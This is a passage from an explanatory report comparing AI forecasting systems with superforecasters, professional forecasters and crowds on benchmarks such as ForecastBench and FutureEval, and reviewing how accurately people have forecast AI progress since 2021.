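Both models' forecasts improved significantly, but taking a plain average of the model's first forecast and the human median worked significantly better than relying on the model's reasoning about how far to trust the crowd.

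The models may have needed to move more than halfway. The study doesn't report how the human median scored on its own at this stage, but the other scores put limits on it. The average of two forecasts scores the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between them. For Claude 2, this means that

human score = 2 × 0.14 − 0.22 + half the mean squared gap = 0.06 + half the mean squared gap.

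The human median would therefore have beaten the average unless Claude 2 and the crowd typically differed by about 40 percentage points or more. That would be a very large gap, so Claude 2 would probably have done best by copying the crowd. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 28 points, so it is harder to say whether copying the crowd would have been best.

### Advising compared with averaging

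When an organiser averages two forecasts, the organiser decides how much each one counts, but when one forecaster advises another, the recipient makes that decision. Advising can therefore beat averaging only if the recipient can tell good advice from bad.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed little sign of doing this. The size of their revisions correlated at 0.88 and 0.87 with their initial distance from the human median, which suggests that they mostly moved a similar fraction of the way each time. This is much like averaging their own forecast with the crowd's and giving the crowd too little weight.

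Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants made a first forecast, saw advice and then gave a final answer. When they saw recommendations from two sources labelled as AI, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight in their final answer. SAGE's volunteers had given theirs about 86%, though the tasks and the kind of advice were very different. Some participants in the game skipped the advice when getting it took an extra step. An organiser who relies on advice can't assume that forecasters will weight it sensibly, or even look at it.

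The organiser can avoid this problem by collecting both forecasts before either side sees the other's. They can then average the two, try different weights as questions resolve, and still show each side the other's forecast afterwards.

### Combining a machine with a crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for news, summarised the most relevant articles and asked two versions of GPT-4 for three forecasts each. It then averaged the six forecasts after trimming the extremes. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting sites and prediction markets. The questions had already resolved, but all opened after the models' training data ended, and the system searched only for articles published before each simulated forecast date.

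The system scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. A weighted average of the two scored 0.146, only 2% better than the crowd alone. The researchers gave the crowd four times the system's weight because that had worked best on an earlier set of 840 questions.

Under the formula for combining two forecasters, the three scores imply a correlation of about 0.83 between the system's errors and the crowd's. With these scores, combining helps only if the correlation is below √(0.149/0.179), or about 0.91. The system just met this condition, and the system's best weight under the formula is about 23%, close to the 20% that the researchers used.

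SAGE's team had found no clear way to predict when a model would beat the crowd. Halawi and colleagues also looked for one, and found that their system did relatively well when the crowd was unsure. On the earlier set of questions, when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd 0.246. Most of that advantage disappeared on the uncertain questions in the new set of 914, where the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240, though a simple average of the two forecasts scored 0.233. When the crowd was nearly certain, the system did worse because it rarely gave very low probabilities.

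By 2025, language models had become more useful to human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several AI agents research a question separately. Another agent then identifies their disagreements and searches for evidence to settle them. A final step moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to hedge towards it.

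Alur and colleagues compared the system with prices from an actively traded prediction market. To combine the two, they looked for the weight w, between 0 and 1, that minimised the average of

(w × AI forecast + (1 − w) × market price − outcome)².

They scored each question using weights fitted to all the others, so a question's own outcome never influenced its combined forecast. The table also shows their results for a smaller set of market questions from ForecastBench.

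| Test | Machine | Crowd or market | Combined | Machine's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, 914 questions | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.20 |
| AIA Forecaster, 1,610 questions from an active market | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| AIA Forecaster, 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the active market, the AI system was less accurate than the market price but still received a third of the weight, and the combined forecast was about 4% better than the price alone. These scores imply an error correlation of about 0.82, almost the same as in Halawi and colleagues' test. The AI forecasts received more weight than in that test mainly because their accuracy was closer to that of the human benchmark.

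The estimates are less precise than they would be with 1,610 independent questions. Alur and colleagues asked about each of 322 markets on five dates, so the five questions about a market share one outcome. They report a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the AI system's weight, which is too narrow if their method treated those five questions as independent.

Because the markets had already resolved, the system's searches could also have found articles revealing the answer. Even a few leaks would look like useful information that the market lacked. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results contained some information from after the forecast date. On ForecastBench, penalising every question with many suspicious results raised the Brier score by only 0.0007. The combination's gain of about 0.005 is much larger, so leaks of this size are unlikely to explain it.

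In the ForecastBench test, the AI system did better than the market, and the combination of the two did slightly worse than the AI system alone. Seeing the market price improved the AI system's score on these questions from 0.085 to 0.075. The second figure matches the score that went into the combination, so the system had apparently already used the price, and averaging it in again added nothing.

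This is also a hint that newer models use advice better than GPT-4 and Claude 2 did. The market alone scored about 0.096, and the system that saw the market price scored 0.075. A plain average of the market and the system without the price would have scored about 0.08 if the two typically differed by about 20 percentage points, as the scores on the active market imply. Because there were only 76 questions and the gap is assumed, this shows only that a model's own judgement of how to weigh the price may no longer be worse than a plain average.

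Machines can also join a human crowd by trading in its market. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents traded on whether published research findings would replicate. Three fields had a human-only market for comparison. It had the lowest error in two of them, and the mixed market had the lowest error in the third. Each field had few markets, so the different results may be mostly due to chance.

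### Who gains from working with a model

Ming's 2026 pilot study looked at differences between people who worked with AI. In the main part, 78 participants from Berkeley, California, discussed questions in teams of three but entered separate forecasts. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other fourteen each had access to one of four models, ranging from small open models to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team answered ten questions from Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

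Ming sorted the 42 people with AI into three groups by how they had worked. "Automators" took the model's answer with little thought of their own, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning both its reasoning and their own.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
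| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

People with AI averaged about 0.136 across all three styles, barely better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. The exception was the nine cyborgs, who scored better than every individual model, though their advantage over the models' average was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Their average was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that they matched or exceeded it.

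Higher scores on reasoning tests predicted better forecasts among people working alone, but not among people with AI. For people with AI, accuracy correlated modestly (0.32) with skill at seeing things from another person's perspective. The correlations with curiosity and intellectual humility were also positive but not statistically significant. The cyborgs scored much higher than other AI users on all three of these traits.

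These results can't show that working like a cyborg makes people more accurate. Ming identified the styles afterwards instead of assigning them, so the people who became cyborgs may already have been better forecasters. Teammates also discussed the same questions, so nine cyborgs provide less evidence than nine independent people would.

Some of the results are also odd. The validators had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, even though they had access to models that scored about 0.05. Ming also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests an error in the data. Ming describes the study as preliminary and is preparing a larger, preregistered replication.

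A separate group of 30 people used a model that Ming had retrained to ask questions and withhold answers. Thirty per cent of them worked as cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study. But people who would otherwise have copied the model's answers did no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience 1 or 2 out of 10.

### The missing trial

There appears to be no published randomised trial in which superforecasters worked with a language model. Nor has anyone published a trial that used one of the leading models of 2025 or 2026 and was as large as Schoenegger and colleagues'. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites only the Schoenegger trial and Ming's pilot in its discussion of people working with AI forecasters. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) mentions experiments on a related task, strategic business decisions, in which language models changed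 how people thought about a problem but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate.

Schoenegger and colleagues warned that the benefit of keeping a person involved might be temporary. They compared forecasting to chess, where people were stronger than machines until about 1994, could still help them for the next ten years, and then fell far behind. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems were about as accurate as superforecasters by the summer of 2026, so experiments with GPT-4 Turbo and members of the public are weak evidence of what the best human forecasters would now add.

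To test whether superforecasters and current models make different enough mistakes to improve each other's forecasts, a trial would need to record forecasts from both independently, then show the model's forecast to a random half of the superforecasters. The organisers could then compare the accuracy of the superforecasters who saw the model's forecast with that of the model alone and of a simple average of the independent forecasts.

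## 2024 to 2026: AI systems forecasting alone against the best people

Whether an expert still has something to add depends partly on how well AI systems forecast by themselves. Two running contests measure this. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered in 2024. In FutureEval, which Metaculus runs, professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season. (A bot is an AI system that researches and answers questions without a person involved.)

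### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which draw on public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Dataset questions suit machines because much of the work is looking up figures and calculating base rates. Market questions more often concern one-off events, so the Forecasting Research Institute regards them as the better test of human-like judgement. Each market question normally comes with the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before answers are due.

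The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered once, on 21 July 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of the benchmark's data and scoring code, counts 57 market questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026, none of which the latest AI systems answered.

The institute compares the two groups by subtracting each question's difficulty from the score. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the platform's price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 market questions and the prices scored 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from entrants' scores.

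The published figure for market questions then adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions and converts the result to the Brier Index:

index = 1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty).

An entrant's index can therefore change even when its forecasts don't, so only figures from the same date are comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions, for example, fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August as harder questions were added to the pool.

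### From a clear gap to likely parity

In ForecastBench's early results, the median forecast of ordinary people ranked second, behind only the superforecasters. Metaculus notes in a review of the field that by October 2025 this median had fallen to 22nd because many language models had overtaken it.

That month the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, who could give their models search tools, retrain them or combine several. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported the first results in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the forecasting company Cassi shared second place, 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. The best model released a year earlier had scored 0.117 and Grok scored 0.102, so the remaining gap was about the same size as a year of progress. If the trend continued, AI systems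 would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

Parity came a little sooner. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi's system first passed them on market questions at the end of June. On 16 July the institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

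The institute tested whether each leading system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. All are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. But a test on limited data can easily miss a real difference, and a system slightly worse than the superforecasters would often produce a p-value of 0.14. The case for parity is strongest for Cassi, whose overall score was closest to theirs. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

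In October the best AI systems built for forecasting were still almost level with the superforecasters, but language models with no special adaptation were far behind. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives overall index scores of 68.9% for the superforecasters, 68.8% for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8% for ordinary people and just over 61% for the unadapted language models.

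The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove much of the doubt about comparing different questions. Harford reported that the institute was gathering more human forecasts, but it does not appear to have published results by early December.

### FutureEval's head-to-head score

FutureEval compares bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus chooses ten professionals based on their forecasting records on the site and how clearly they explain their forecasts. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could forecast only in the last hour and a half. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

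Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't qualify through luck on the questions used to compare bots with professionals. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

If the answer turns out to be "yes", the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

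If the answer is "no", the formula uses the probabilities the two teams gave to "no". For example, if the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score −22 if it happens and +47 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%.

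| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% less |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% less |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% less |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% less |
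| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% less |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals in the first four seasons, which surprised Metaculus. Almost the whole gap then closed between mid-2025 and early 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the spring analysis, was published in September, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) followed on 1 December.

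The summer score is closer to zero, but its interval in the table, inferred from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, is nearly twice as wide as the spring's. Pooling the two seasons gives the professionals a lead of about one point, with a margin of error of about three. A large advantage for either side is therefore unlikely on questions like these, but a small one is quite possible.

Although the averages were similar, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions in spring, while the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers (+3.5) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), though only nine questions were multiple-choice.

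### Why individual professionals still ranked higher

When Metaculus ranked the professionals and bots individually in spring, the best bot came tenth, behind nine of the ten professionals. By summer the professionals' advantage had shrunk, but Wilson reports that they still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

The teams were almost level even though the individual professionals were better than the individual bots. One likely reason is that the professionals could see one another's forecasts. This probably made their forecasts more alike, so taking the median improved their accuracy less. The bots worked separately, so more of their errors could cancel out.

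The ranking also added up points across questions, which penalised bots that didn't answer them all. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points a question in spring, better than six of the professionals, but came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Having fewer answers also makes its average less certain.

### Ten good bots beat 274

Combining a few bots helped. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The differences among those team sizes were too small to say which was best. Accuracy fell as teams grew from ten to about 50 bots, then levelled off.

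In the summer results, the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, meaning it assigned about 11% less probability to the actual outcomes than the professionals did. Including the other bots erased most of the progress since 2024.

A weak bot helps a team only if its errors offset those of the others, and many of the bots were too similar for that. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 of the bots, using the same prompt with different language models, some of them old. Even the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The developer of the best open-source bot added Grok partly because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

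ACE produced a similar result with people. A plain average of elite teams' forecasts beat a sophisticated formula applied to ordinary teams' forecasts. An organiser combining bots should first find out which ones forecast well, then choose several of those that make different mistakes.

### Inside a leading bot

Cassi's system was the top AI entrant on ForecastBench in July 2026 and came sixth among the bots in FutureEval's spring season. Bastani and colleagues describe the version that the company entered in autumn 2025:

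1. The system breaks the question into smaller questions and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves pages from the web and keeps those that are relevant and recent.
3. Two of OpenAI's models, o3 and GPT-5, make forecasts from this material.
4. Another language model examines their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares that forecast with the market price. If they differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and can change it.

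The fifth step improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01. Cassi made no final statistical correction for overconfidence or underconfidence, because it found that current models were already well calibrated. This may not be true of every bot, since Metaculus found that such a correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025.

xAI used a much simpler method. It gave Grok the question, search tools and a way to run code, generated eight forecasts and averaged them. That tied with Cassi's pipeline, so a better model can apparently make up for a simpler process.

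On Metaculus, though, elaborate systems have overtaken bots that use a single prompt. The best single-prompt bot that Metaculus ran came second of 96 in spring 2025, and 18th of 173 a year later. Metaculus's bots all search for news, answer the same prompt five times and combine the answers. Letting a model reason for longer also helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared, but switching search providers made no clear difference.

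### Was the human benchmark fair?

Good Judgment rejected the institute's announcement within days. In *Not So Fast*, the company repeats its complaint that the human forecasts date from 2024. It adds that the superforecasters who made them worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers.

The human forecasts are old, which is a real weakness that only new ones can fix. The complaint that the forecasters worked alone is less convincing, because the benchmark is the median of 39 people's forecasts, which removes much of their individual error. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd. AI systems can also combine several forecasts, as Cassi's does, so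 neither side clearly has the advantage. The lack of updating applied to both sides, since AI systems also give one forecast for each market question.

Both objections apply less to FutureEval than to ForecastBench, because FutureEval's professionals were forecasting in 2026 and could discuss each question. They were still only about a point ahead. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were winning "by a large margin". That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but Metaculus had not yet published its 2026 results.

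Good Judgment's criticism of the questions is stronger. It points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks for which there is little data. FutureEval's questions are more varied but resolve within months. The evidence for parity therefore covers short-term questions with clear answers and may not apply to questions about the next decade.

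### Do the machines just copy the market?

The other main objection is that an AI system can do well on market questions by repeating the market price it is given. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculates that ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5% on market questions without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9%. Those models couldn't search for news, so they had little other information. A system with good search tools should depend less on the price.

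Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, without which some entries would appear to beat the market by luck.

Two entries came close. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two results can fairly be read without the correction because other people had named both entries before the analysis. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark before they had made any forecasts, but it is weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already topped a leaderboard based on many of the same questions. Cassi probably improved on the market, but by less than 0.022.

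The test was also harder than Dominus implies by describing entrants as losing to the price they were shown. Their forecasts were scored against the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. On questions with both prices, the newer one scored 0.077 and the older one 0.084 (lower is better), so an entrant could improve on the price in its prompt and still count as worse than the market. On the published leaderboard, 75% of entries were no better than the older price and 88% were no better than the newer one.

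The superforecasters also saw market prices and used them, so this gave the machines no unfair advantage over them. One superforecaster wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". But it does mean that the market questions measure how much a forecaster can add to a market, and by that standard the best AI systems have improved quickly. In April, according to Good Judgment, the best AI system had an index of 75.8% on market questions. Given the average difficulty at the time, that works out at about 0.002 worse than the market price. By August, Cassi's lead over the market was slightly larger than the superforecasters'.

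The objection is serious for most of the other entries. On a question with an active market, an organiser would usually do better to use the price than an average AI entrant's forecast. A score that a model earned with prices in its prompt is also a poor guide to its accuracy on questions that have no market.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did as well as the market and, according to its output, relied on market trackers, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. This is evidence that an AI system may add nothing to a very active market. But the central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and the AI part of the test was a backtest, so the test can't show how the best systems compare with superforecasters more generally.

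### Live tournaments and trading profits

Until 2026, most claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from backtests. In May 2026, Metaculus still distrusted backtests because the models or their search tools might have had access to the answers. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) draws much of its evidence from live contests, which remove that risk. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a public tournament with about fifty questions, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third.

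Bots did even better in the summer Cup. On 20 August they held first place and five of the top ten, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now also works with Preseen.

The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because a single tournament involves a lot of luck. The spring Cup had more than a thousand human entrants, and only two of the ten best were also in the top ten when Alexander checked the summer standings. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

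Alexander also reports that one company's founder had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. People whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, so such stories are a biased sample even if they are all true. Alexander points out that a bot can trade in hundreds of markets a week, so it can make more money than an equally accurate person. In July he judged the best people and bots too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

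By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people on traditional questions. FutureEval's summer results support "equal" but not "beat", at least for the kind of questions Metaculus asks.

It is unclear whether the machines will move far ahead. Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the remaining error comes from chance, so people are already near the limit. Parity is consistent with this prediction, but also with machines passing people on the way to being much better. Another year or two of live results should help distinguish the two possibilities.

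### What parity does to the case for hybrids

When a machine forecasts as well as an expert, combining the two becomes more valuable, but combining the machine with an untrained person becomes riskier. The index figures Harford reports convert roughly to Brier scores of 0.097 for both the best AI system and the superforecasters, and 0.138 for ordinary people. The table shows the scores that the formula for two forecasters gives for a plain average of the human and machine forecasts. The first correlation is close to those implied by earlier comparisons of AI systems with crowds and markets, and the second is a more pessimistic assumption.

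| Forecast averaged with the machine's | Error correlation of 0.83 | Error correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (machine alone) | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people's | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Superforecasters' | 0.089 | 0.095 |

Averaging ordinary people's forecasts with the machine's makes the machine's forecasts 10% to 17% worse. Even at the lower correlation, the best weight for ordinary people's forecasts is about 2%. Averaging in the superforecasters' forecasts instead makes the machine's 3% to 9% better. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has published the error correlation between superforecasters and the best systems of 2026. The superforecasters' score is for the median forecast of 39 people, and one expert would probably help less.

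Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. The table gives some support for this, and parity between the two doesn't refute it. But Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work. It says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client projects, though it describes the sample as small.

FutureEval's professionals may already be hybrids. Metaculus notes that they use language models too, and de Neufville says the same of top forecasters in general. If so, experts with AI help now have no detectable lead over bots with no human help. That would be discouraging for the usual kind of hybrid, in which a person consults a model and then decides. It would be less informative about averaging, since an organiser could still gain by combining the professionals' final forecasts with the bots'.

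Experts might add most by catching mistakes that a machine can't detect. Bot developers told Metaculus that their systems sometimes treated an open question as settled and gave a near-certain answer. One bot lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. De Neufville adds that bots can't read some web pages that people can. A person who checks for such faults needs to understand the question and its sources, but doesn't have to be better than the machine at estimating probabilities. But developers can fix many of these faults, so this advantage may not last.

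Involving people can also have benefits other than accuracy. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because experts and decision-makers have to think through possible futures together, which they don't do if a machine just gives them a number.

Metaculus could measure part of what experts add without running another tournament. Both teams forecast the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts, so Metaculus could average the two teams' forecasts and compare the average's score with the bot team's score alone.

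## 2021 to 2026: how well people have forecast AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics, conflict and economics. AI progress is a harder test of general forecasting skill because the field changes quickly and has few close precedents. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

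In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared their first forecasts with the results.

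The biggest miss was on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted that it would reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57% and the best system scored 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was a little faster than forecast on a video benchmark and a little slower on one that tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

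The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low only because researchers published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question resolved. Without that score, the best result would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been slightly too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities on some questions, which made them look more confident than they were. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety used a tool without that limit and still gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

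Steinhardt then entered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so both were close to what he expected. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. Spotting this required technical knowledge that a good general forecaster might not have.

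His forecast for 2024 was less successful. Although he had learned from the first surprise, his median of 80.7% on MATH was too low. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, under the rules of the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). That was still below his 95th percentile of 97.5%.

An analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, found that participants in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators.

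### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with subject experts more directly in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people from the two groups forecast risks to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

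| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each benchmark figure is the forecast probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' would happen by chance about once in 1,000 tries, and one as low as the experts' about once in 25. But better language models drove all four results, so the questions were far from independent, and the table shows something closer to one large miss than four separate ones.

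Many of the superforecasters had not noticed how fast the field was moving. Steinhardt points out that their initial forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of only 55%, when Minerva had just scored 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and one participant wrote that Steinhardt's first results were "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters' final probabilities were still too low.

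Across all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* adds that both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

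The climate questions may help explain why the experts' advantage on AI didn't hold across all questions. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect optimism as well as knowledge.

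Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was probably better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

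### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 people took part. Most were early in their careers and said they had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed their forecasts. The last column below shows how many of the participants' 80% intervals contained the right answer.

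| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
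| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. It was much too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Most of the interval figures are close to 80%, so the participants judged their own uncertainty reasonably well, except about revenue.

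The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. In December 2024, soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors offset each other, so the overall median was accurate.

Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

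Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026. The figure depends on the method, since averaging the original data over individual predictions instead of categories also gives 75%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by mid-2025, while the real best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

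Forecasting well in 2025 didn't guarantee good forecasts for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her mid-January forecast of how long a software task AI could complete looked clearly too low by early March.

### The first results from LEAP

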